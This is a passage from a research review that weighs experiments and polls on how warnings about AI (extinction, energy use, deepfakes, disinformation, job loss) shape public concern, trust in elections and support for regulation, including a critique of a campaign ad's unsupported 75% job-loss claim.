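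A small fall is harder to rule out. A simple average of the impact results from Studies 2 and 3 is about −0.15, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.06. People see far more than five headlines in a year, so if each batch of five reduced concern a little, the total fall could be large. It could also be zero if people get used to the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi measured answers once, after a short text, so their experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities. The experiments also don't show how people respond to a long argument about catastrophe.

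Ratings are also an imperfect test of a theory about scarce attention. A participant can give every danger a 9, but a voter who cares about ten problems still has one vote, and a volunteer has limited time. Rankings would test the theory better, because moving one danger up means moving another down. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings in the first two studies, along with support for a petition on responsible AI, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Another gap, noticed by a reader of the LessWrong essay, is whether talk of present harms distracts people from extinction. One group read only about immediate harms, so the data could help answer this, but the article's text gives no figures for it.

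### Money, news and lawmakers' time

Headlines about extinction might distract a parliament even if they don't distract individual readers. A minister who worries equally about deepfakes and extinction has to choose which bill to introduce this year, and a foundation has to choose whom to fund. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

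When the study came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, drew the same distinction between the opinions of individuals and the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he said that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear had not come true for coalitions either. He said that people who campaign on catastrophic risk and people who campaign on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

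His example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the most severe risks. Britain's international summit the following month fits the critics' prediction better, because three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation.

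Funding for work on present harms continued in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its previous grant. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have begun considering this one before the warnings.

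News coverage also differs from what the critics feared. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks in AI news from around the world into six categories. Societal risks ranked first, legal risks second, and existential risks fifth, ahead only of environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with academic papers and found that journalists put more weight on tangible harms, such as misinformation and economic damage, than the papers did.

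The critics' claim about institutions is still unproven, and the few available facts are some evidence against its stronger forms. Fifth place does not show how many stories about wage theft or wrongful arrests an editor would have run if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a law that covers bias might have covered it better without such talk. Researchers cannot randomly assign one parliament to hear about extinction and another to hear nothing. They could follow journalists, funders and legislators over time, but causation would still be hard to prove.

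### Benefits against risks

People who want to calm the public about AI often describe its benefits. Two experiments compared a message about benefits with a warning and asked participants about policy.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read a text presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Those who read about progress were more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference. Comparing two opposing texts cannot show whether the hopeful one raised support, the frightening one lowered it, or both.

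Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, solved that problem by adding a control group. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message, a negative one or none. The positive message said that AI could save about 8% of the energy used in buildings by 2050, or 40% with the help of energy policies and cleaner power. The negative message said that adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses. Half of each message group read that the figures came from a scientist's work and half that they came from a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

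Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the control group's average and the change each message produced.

| Opinion | Control group | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
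| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |

The abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of the positive messages, but the fall of 4.2 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.069), even on a one-sided test. Such a test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the P value when the result goes that way. The rise of 5.4 points after the negative message was significant on the same test (P = 0.027). The strongest evidence is for the gap of almost 10 points between the two groups of readers, which is much too large to attribute to chance. Good news and bad news about AI's energy use lead to different levels of support for regulation, but it is less certain that good news alone reduces it.

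Both messages changed beliefs roughly five times as much as they changed support for regulation. One reason may be that support was already high, and many participants wanted stricter rules whatever they thought about electricity. Support for subsidies changed much more after the positive message, probably because that message was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidy was for heating and cooling them. A general message about AI may therefore do little for a campaigner who wants a particular law.

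The negative message also affected opinions on subjects it never mentioned. Its readers expected AI to be worse for humanity than the control group did, and planned a smaller increase in their use of chatbots. The positive message did not raise people's hopes for humanity to a comparable degree. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the positive text was only about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. Still, the result bears on the distraction hypothesis, because a warning about electricity made people gloomier about AI as a whole, which suggests that worries about one danger may add to worries about others.

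Readers of the negative message also expected AI to be worse for their own lives and work, but those two effects disappear when Brodeur and colleagues do not adjust for people's backgrounds, or when they follow their preregistered plan exactly. The effect on hopes for humanity remains in both cases. They had a sensible reason to depart from the plan, which excluded anyone who could not say at the end what the study was about. Control participants, who had read nothing about the environment, were more likely to answer that it was about AI and employment. Excluding them would have left a control group that differed from the other groups from the start.

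## Warnings that deepfakes and disinformation threaten democracy

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that a computer has generated or altered so that a person seems to do or say something they never did. Both could mislead voters. Journalists, politicians and researchers have urged people to be on their guard, but these warnings may also make people doubt true reports and fair elections.

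Researchers disagree about how large the danger is. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes three successive views. The first was that disinformation has powerful effects, the second reacted by calling its effects on attitudes and actions "limited or zero", and the third is that some falsehoods matter in some circumstances. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) attribute much of the public's worry to a low opinion of other people's judgement.

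The evidence on deepfakes is also mixed. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments with 5,724 people in autumn 2020, which gave little sign that deepfakes fool voters better than older kinds of fakery. The technology has improved since. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), only 16.4% of participants identified a deepfake after watching it, and 58.7% were convinced that synthetic videos were real. However, someone can mistake a deepfake for a real video without changing their vote.

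### An alarmist article and a balanced one

In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) tested whether alarm about disinformation is itself harmful. They reasoned that people who think the other party's voters fell for lies have an excuse to ignore those voters' arguments and reject their election victories.

The researchers recruited 1,800 Americans through Prolific on 9 May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They excluded ten who failed an attention check and randomly assigned the other 1,790 to three groups of about 600. Two groups each read a different news-style article, and the control group read nothing. Neither article was specifically about AI. The alarmist article stressed the dangers of online disinformation, citing research on how false news spreads and how its effects persist after a correction, along with governments' assessments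 and reactions. The balanced article described the same studies in almost the same words, but added research showing that online disinformation has limited reach and effects.

The table shows how each article changed answers on scales from 1 to 7 compared with the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Opinion | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up news is a problem in the country | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
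| Satisfaction with how democracy works in the US | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
| Support for exempting politicians and news organisations from fact checks | −0.16 (−0.32 to 0.00) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) |
| Acceptance of election results | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |
| Support for free political debate | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) | +0.01 (−0.18 to 0.20) |
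| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.09) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |

The alarmist article made people slightly more worried about disinformation, slightly less satisfied with American democracy and slightly more supportive of restricting speech. The questions about speech included the drawbacks of restriction. For example, one was whether the government should restrict false information "even if it limits people from freely publishing or accessing information". Thierer predicted that panics would lead legislators to seek controls on information, and the article moved public opinion slightly in that direction.

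The article could raise worry only a little, because the control group already rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also expect small effects to add up, since people encounter such warnings constantly, but they tested only one article.

Even for this one alarmist article, the evidence of effects on satisfaction with democracy and support for restricting speech is weak. Both intervals only just exclude zero. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the article's seven results would raise the P values of the three significant ones to about 0.10. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch preregistered these predictions, which strengthens the evidence, but they also say that others should check the result on satisfaction. A direct comparison of the two articles is also inconclusive. Support for restricting speech was about 0.17 points higher after the alarmist article than after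 the balanced one, with a rough interval from −0.01 to 0.35.

The balanced article lowered worry almost five times as much as the alarmist article raised it, but did not change satisfaction with democracy or support for restrictions. In the control group, people who worried more about disinformation also supported restrictions more (a correlation of 0.37) and were less satisfied with democracy (−0.18). If worry caused those opinions, a large fall in worry should have changed them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people demand protection when threatened more readily than they give it up when reassured. Another explanation is that worry has little influence on these opinions, and that the alarmist article's small effects were partly due to chance.

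"Balanced" may also be the wrong word for the second article. In a pilot study with 150 people, readers rated how big a problem each article made disinformation out to be, from 1 (no problem at all) to 7 (extremely big). The alarmist article averaged 6.72 and the balanced one 2.19. Readers took the balanced article to mean that disinformation hardly matters, so the experiment compared an alarmist article with one that was close to reassuring.

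In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested balanced and reassuring messages separately, alongside an alarmist one, with about 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. The alarmist message presented misinformation as an imminent threat to democracy. The reassuring message played the threat down, and the balanced one acknowledged it but stressed what individuals can do. In their preliminary results, the alarmist message increased perceived threat and polarisation compared with the other two. The balanced message made people more willing to speak up against false claims, which fits the evidence that fear appeals work better when they offer a believable remedy.

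None of the three messages changed satisfaction with democracy. Americans may react differently from Austrians and Czechs, but this experiment was more than twice the size of the American one. The claim that an alarming article makes people less satisfied with democracy therefore depends on a single borderline result.

### From faked campaign videos to a ban on AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), a later paper by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke, reports a June 2024 experiment on 1,985 Americans. A control group read nothing, and three other groups each read a short text that began by saying that candidates from all parties use AI.

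One text, about deception, described how campaigns "produce videos depicting fictional scenarios involving their opposing candidates", such as a rival making controversial statements, and noted that the videos are often captivating but pure fiction. Another was about saving money by having AI write emails and speeches. The last was about voter outreach, such as sending a young parent a message on education reform.

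Participants then said whether they wanted an immediate, temporary ban on building and using powerful AI systems. In the control group, 29% said yes, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. With nearly 500 people in each group, the interval for that difference runs from roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. Across all four groups, 32.5% said yes, which implies 31% or 32% among those who read about emails or outreach. So reading about deception increased support for a ban, while merely reading about AI in politics had little effect.

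A nine-point rise in support for the ban is large for a text of three short paragraphs, especially as the ban would cover systems that have nothing to do with elections. The text was calm, with no prediction of disaster and no call for a ban, so a plain account of misuse can raise support for a drastic policy. As with the warning about AI's electricity use, a message about one present harm changed opinions about AI in general.

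However, the text did not make people think elections were less fair. It also did not lower their opinion of the parties, which is less surprising because it blamed all of them. In a further experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, Jungherr and colleagues told some participants that candidates of one particular party were using AI to deceive voters, and gave a control group no information. Democrats and Republicans saw the behaviour as a breach of the rules even when their own party was responsible, but they did not like their own party any less. Independents did not lower their opinion of either party. Support for halting AI rose again among Democrats, whichever party the text blamed.

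Jungherr and colleagues regard the extra support for a ban as an unwelcome side effect, because sweeping bans could delay harmless uses of AI. People who want a halt would consider that support a success. The researchers also caution that public support often fails to produce a law, citing American gun control as an example.

News readers mostly see the message about deception, which raised support for a ban. Jungherr and colleagues analysed 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections and found that 64% discussed deception, while only 9% discussed campaign operations or voter outreach.

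### Doubting real videos

A general warning about deepfakes might still help if it made people better at spotting them. In 2020, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested whether it did, and they reported the results in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). Their warning appeared directly above a video and began, "WARNING: Computer scientists are increasingly concerned about 'DeepFake' videos." It then explained that a computer can now convincingly alter a video to make people appear to say things they never said, but it didn't state whether the video below was real.

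In the first experiment, 1,396 participants watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. A random half of each group also saw the warning. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real recording by 0.73. The difference between those effects was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that warnings raise suspicion of real videos more. People could not tell the two videos apart without the warning, and the experiment found no evidence that it helped them.

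The second experiment used only a real video of a real politician. In 2002 Mitt Romney, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, promised in a debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican, and so had some reason to find it odd. The share who agreed that it was a deepfake was 24.2% without the warning and 34.6% with it. The warning also reduced the share who correctly answered that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

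These effects are larger and clearer than those of the alarmist article, but the setting helped produce them. Participants read the warning immediately before the video, and many probably took it as a comment on that video. Someone who reads a newspaper story about deepfakes and sees a speech a few days later may not connect the two. Both videos also showed a politician saying something unexpected, which is when people most easily become suspicious. Ternovski and colleagues caution against applying their results to every kind of information about deepfakes.

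### Why less belief is not better judgement

A warning can protect people from fakes without improving their judgement. Suppose people watch a mix of real and faked videos and say which ones they believe.

| What people saw first | Believe real videos | Believe faked videos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| A general warning | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Effective training | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

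The general warning makes people say "fake" more often, which lowers belief in real and faked videos by 15 points each. The gap between the two belief rates, a simple measure of discernment (the ability to tell true from false), therefore stays the same. A researcher who tested the warning only on faked videos would miss this and report a success. If half the videos are fake, people judge 60% of them correctly before the warning (80% of the real ones and 40% of the fakes) and 60% after it (65% and 55%).

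In everyday life most videos of politicians are real, which makes the general warning look worse. If 100 of 2,000 videos are fake, the warning cuts the number of fakes the average viewer believes by 15, from 60 to 45, but it also makes that viewer reject 285 (15%) of the 1,900 real videos. The warning would be worthwhile only if believing a fake did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a real video. A fake that could start a riot might do that much harm, and Price's case for accepting false alarms would then apply. But the training in the last row stops the viewer from believing 20 fakes without reducing belief in real videos.

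Politicians can also exploit the extra doubt. After Donald Trump posted a video in January 2021 conceding the election, some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake. For *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) interviewed Nate Persily of Stanford before the 2026 midterm elections. Persily worried more about real footage being dismissed as fake than about voters being duped, because anyone caught on camera can now make that claim.

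In one advertisement from that campaign, Ken Paxton, a Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivering remarks that Talarico had really made, but with some of the wording changed and some of the context missing. Because the video mixed real and fake material, voters would have been misled whether they believed all of it or none of it.

Surveys suggest that many Americans feel unsure about what they are seeing. The poll figure in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) can include only people who believe they later discovered the deception. It leaves out voters who never noticed a fake, and may include some who mistook a genuine advertisement for one.

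Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 1,000 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and about as many after it. In both surveys, people who thought they had seen more AI-generated campaign material had less confidence in the results. Seeing fakes, or hearing that they are everywhere, may have lowered their confidence. But people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that a video is fake, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

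### Training and facts

Supporters of public warnings can reply that vague warnings are the problem, and that specific ones would teach people what to look for. But some earlier tips on spotting fake images also made people worse at recognising real ones. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tried to avoid this in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, and tested people on both real and fake images.

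They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons:

- a written description of common errors in deepfake images, such as inconsistent lighting
- the same description with example images
- a game of finding the errors
- practice at judging images, with feedback after each answer
- an explanation of how AI generates images.

Participants then judged whether each of 15 images was real or fake. The lessons improved recognition of deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, while trust in real images held steady. This result resembles the last row of the invented table and is good evidence that teaching people to spot deepfakes need not make them doubt real images. A researcher on another study reported in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes in video and audio.

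Training still has limits. People in an experiment know they are looking for fakes, whereas at home they are scrolling past many other things. Lessons about odd lighting or misshapen hands will also stop working as image generators stop making those mistakes, and people will need retraining. General familiarity with the subject is no substitute. In the Utah Valley University study, people who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those not at all familiar (41% and 42% correct).

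PsyPost reported that in experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake.

Another approach is to give people facts before they see a false claim, which researchers call prebunking. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) describes experiments in which reading about the measures that protect elections from fraud raised people's confidence in election results and reduced their belief in fraud. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, thinks the approach works because the facts are new to people.

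One of these experiments, with 2,000 participants, tested the facts with and without the warning. According to Scientific American, belief in false claims about elections was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who read the facts along with a warning that they might hear conspiracy theories, and 10.6% among people who read the facts alone. The difference between the last two figures is small, but the message clearly didn't need the warning to work.

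These false claims were about election fraud rather than AI, which makes them easier to prebunk because officials can explain in advance how they count and check votes. Officials can't rebut a faked video of a candidate before it appears, which may be the night before an election, but they can tell voters ahead of time where to find reliable information about it.

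## An advertisement saying AI will take most jobs

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, judged messages about AI by whether they win votes. Its slides, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, end with the script of a test advertisement, which begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." The script warns of mass unemployment, foreclosures and chaos, then proposes an "American Stability Plan". Anyone who loses a job to AI would get a new one, with income protected up to $250,000. Health care would be guaranteed without premiums, and nobody willing to work would lose their home. The corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it all.

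### What Blue Rose measured

Blue Rose tests messages in online survey experiments and measures how much each one increases support for Democrats. One slide pools results from more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media and influencers, which the firm tested between January 2025 and March 2026. Blue Rose concludes that "AI-specific populism" increased support for Democrats more than other topics did, and gives the script as an example.

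This is a better test than asking people which slogan they prefer, but it doesn't measure perceived risk. A warehouse worker who already expects a robot to replace him might learn nothing about AI from the advertisement, but move towards the Democrats because he likes the promise of free health care. His sister might believe the 75% figure and be terrified, but not change her vote because she trusts Republicans more on the economy. Blue Rose would count the advertisement as a success with him and a failure with her, although only she became more worried.

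The script also combines a warning with a plan, so its score cannot show which of them moved people. If the script added four points to Democratic support, the warning alone might add one point and the plan alone three, or each might add nothing without the other, as Witte's theory suggests. To find out, Blue Rose would have to test the warning and the plan separately as well as together. It would also need to test a version that does not accuse the other side of working "for the bots".

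The plan could plausibly explain much of the advertisement's effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that 57.1% of the public supported a job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Among Blue Rose's respondents, 54% preferred that the government create good-paying jobs, while 17% preferred that it give people money directly.

The slides don't give the size of the effect, and a high rank can be partly luck. *Republicans Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026*, a memo from the House Democrats' campaign committee (DCCC), describes a 2025 project in which Blue Rose collected 19,636 responses on 63 messages, or about 310 per message if the firm divided them evenly. If half of people support Democrats, a comparison between 310 viewers and a control group of the same size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.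 Adjusting for people's past votes would reduce that margin, but many differences between single videos would still be too small to distinguish from chance. Even if 1,000 videos had no effect, about 25 would appear to help Democrats by a statistically significant amount.

The average for a whole topic is more reliable. But nobody randomly assigned topics to scriptwriters, so the AI videos may have done well because they were newer or better written. Other themes also do well in these tests. According to *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance*, seven of ten messages about solutions to rising costs scored in the top tenth of all the messages Blue Rose had tested.

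According to a press report quoted in the blog post *the message factory* (2025), Blue Rose doesn't share its methodology, and critics question who takes part in its web panels. Jake Grumbach of the University of California, Berkeley, joked that people who rate campaign messages online for consumer rewards are running the Democratic Party.

### Where the 75% figure stands

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours technology-led growth, attacked the slides. It objected most strongly to the 75% figure, which it said has "no credible empirical basis", and it accused Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". Blue Rose does not appear to have replied publicly.

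ITIF is right about the figure. The script doesn't name anyone who made the projection, and prominent forecasts are far lower. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the gloomiest people in the industry. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recounts his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In October 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs updated its own estimate, saying that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 9%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

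The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They considered a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work. The economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, their median forecasts for 2030 were that 59.1% of adults would have a job or be looking for one, down from 62.6% in 2025, and that 6% of those people would be unemployed. Together these figures imply that

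59.1% × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 56%

of adults would have a job, compared with about 60% in 2025. If three quarters of jobs disappeared and nothing replaced them, the share would be about 15%.

The economists may be too cautious. They answered before most of the advances of 2026, and they surprisingly expected 94% of the workforce to have jobs when machines can do nearly all industrial work. But in the working paper behind the survey (2026), the median employee of an AI company also expected only a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work.

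The shortfall in jobs so far is much smaller than any of these forecasts, and economists disagree about whether AI caused it. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. A month later, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted, perhaps partly because AI has slowed hiring. That is about 1% of all American jobs.

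AI could still eventually do most work. But the script says this is projected to happen within five years, and a candidate who broadcast it would struggle to name anyone who has made that projection. The exaggeration may also be unnecessary. Testing the same script with Amodei's figures would show whether it wins any extra votes.

### ITIF's other criticisms

ITIF also accused Blue Rose of leading with its most alarming numbers. The slides report that 69% of people think an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF called that question science fiction and said Blue Rose had buried a more balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, so "buried" is too strong. ITIF was also selective in leaving out a question about AI's long-term impact on society, on which only 18% were optimistic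 and 39% were pessimistic.

The criticism applies more to the slides' opening summary, where Blue Rose writes that anxiety about AI "has shifted from a personal concern to a societal crisis". The figures on job worries come from one survey in March 2026, which can't show a change over time.

Another complaint is about a question that asked what the government should put first as AI grows. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. The other was to give the companies incentives so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred the first option by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. Donald Trump's voters also preferred it, by 50% to 24%.

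ITIF called this a false choice, since a country can both help workers and encourage innovation. The wording is also lopsided, because helping workers means lower profits for technology companies, while competing means other people lose their jobs. The result shows which way people lean when they have to choose, and it is compatible with the support for American leadership in AI that other polls find. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* says the 58% agree that helping displaced workers should be the government's "top priority", although Blue Rose offered only two priorities.

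### Worry about society and worry about one's own job

Job loss is also the highest-ranked theme when campaigners test short messages about AI. The Blue Rose survey of 11 March 2026, with 6,594 respondents, gives some idea of what people fear when they hear about it.

| How concerned are you about... | Concerned | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The government having no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% | 16% |
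| Young people finding fewer jobs because of AI | 79% | 17% |
| AI eliminating industries faster than new ones appear | 77% | 19% |
| AI driving down wages for people like you | 72% | 22% |
| You or a family member losing a job to AI in the next year | 56% | 38% |
| You or a family member losing a job in the next year | 52% | 42% |

People worry more about what AI will do to the country than about what it will do to their own household. But part of the gap comes from the time frame, since only the two questions about losing a job are limited to the next year. The question about wages for "people like you" is also personal but has no time limit, and 72% are worried about that, not far below the 79% who are worried about the government's lack of a plan.

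In the last two rows, worry about losing a job for any reason is four points lower than worry about losing one to AI. This is odd, because anyone worried about losing a job to AI is worried about losing a job. With so many respondents, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning AI probably brings a vivid cause to mind, or prompts people to express a general dislike of it. Either way, the 56% is not a reliable measure of how many families expect to lose a job to AI within a year.

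People who worry about AI's effects on their own lives may also differ from those who worry about its effects on society. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey in which people who work mainly for status worried a good deal about AI replacing them, but less about its effects on society. A campaign that tells everyone "your job is on the line" may therefore not reach people who worry mainly about their children's prospects or the country's.

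### Distrust of reassurance

Even if alarm about jobs is inaccurate, the public may not believe leaders' reassurances. On 10 March 2026, Blue Rose asked 2,716 people how much they trusted two statements by leaders in government and the technology industry. Only 26% trusted the statement that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67% distrusted it, including 32% who distrusted it completely. Slightly more people, 36%, trusted the statement that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone, while 56% distrusted it.

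These answers don't show whether people distrust the claims or the people making them. The question named two unpopular groups of leaders, so respondents might believe the same forecast from an independent economist. In the Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, researchers removed the names from public figures' quotations about AI. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, then the Republican senator Josh Hawley, and less with Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen. So technology executives' unpopularity can't fully explain the distrust, though the quotations also differed in many other ways.

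People who distrust a reassuring message may still be affected by it. Blue Rose asked people about reassurance but did not test whether hearing it changed their other opinions. A much larger European-led experiment did test this, using speeches by an invented politician.

### One speech in three versions

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a paper from the research institute RFBerlin. The preregistered experiment ran in October and early November 2024. A control group read nothing, and three groups each read a short speech about automation and AI.

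The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Like the Blue Rose script, the pessimistic speech combined alarm with a remedy, but its remedy was vague.

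Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three speeches. The table gives the change from the control group in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene (64% in the control group) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
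| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (45% in the control group) | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |

The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention a little, and the pessimistic speech increased it by more than twice as much. But the pessimistic speech didn't make people noticeably more willing to sign anything. The estimated increase was 0.8 points, with an interval from about −1.7 to 3.3.

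The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true only of the optimistic and balanced speeches. Readers of the balanced speech were about four points less willing to sign than readers of the pessimistic one, a statistically significant difference. This favours alarm, or at least counts against telling people that the future is uncertain and that the politician will look after both sides. Everyone who read a speech had to pass a quiz on it before continuing, but fatigue from the quiz probably doesn't explain the result, because willingness to sign did not fall among readers of the pessimistic speech.

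The decline was clearest in the United States, where it was about five points for both speeches. It was smaller and not statistically significant in Germany and Italy, although Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries.

About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did when given a link at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so the experiment shows how the speeches affected people's intentions to sign, but not whether they affected actual signing.

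The speeches also did not make readers more afraid of losing their own jobs and, if anything, made them slightly more optimistic about their own prospects. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people respond to messages about AI more out of concern for society than for themselves, which fits the pattern in the Blue Rose survey.

Unlike most experiments on AI messages, this one checked whether the effects lasted. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in their demand for intervention. With roughly 750 people per group, they would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one of 3 points. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have outweighed the effect of a short speech. A campaign would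 repeat its message many times, and the experiment didn't test whether repetition would make the effect last.

### Why politicians might avoid the subject

Nearly two thirds of the control group wanted politicians to act, yet AI hardly featured in the main parties' platforms or in their leaders' Facebook posts. Battiston and colleagues think the effects of the speeches help explain this, because parties look for issues that divide voters and energise their own side, whereas the speeches mostly weakened people's existing views. Optimists who read about job losses became more concerned, pessimists who read about new jobs became less concerned, and a larger share of those still willing to sign a petition chose the balanced one.

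The researchers argue that the public is therefore too moderate for an extreme message from populist parties. The problem for traditional parties is that alarm about jobs does not produce a clear demand for their usual policies. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by similar small amounts. Politicians also don't know who will lose their jobs, so they don't know which voters to address.

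This is a reasonable account of voters, but the researchers did not ask any politicians for their reasons. A simpler explanation than polarisation is that politicians say little about AI because voters consider other issues more important. AI had risen faster in importance than any other issue in the Blue Rose slides, but it still ranked only 29th out of 39. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* made the same ranking sound more impressive by reporting that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

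The Blue Rose results suggest that talking about AI wins votes, while the RFBerlin results suggest that it rarely moves anyone to act. Both can be true, because someone can switch party without signing a petition. The messages also differed, as the Blue Rose script offers specific benefits and RFBerlin's invented politician offered a "fair and just transition". Timing matters too, because TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* cites Quinnipiac polls in which the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, well after the RFBerlin experiment.

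Some politicians have since changed their minds. In September 2026, *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders were still reluctant to take up the backlash against technology companies. By the end of October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described Democrats who had begun to make anxiety about AI part of their plans for the next presidential election.

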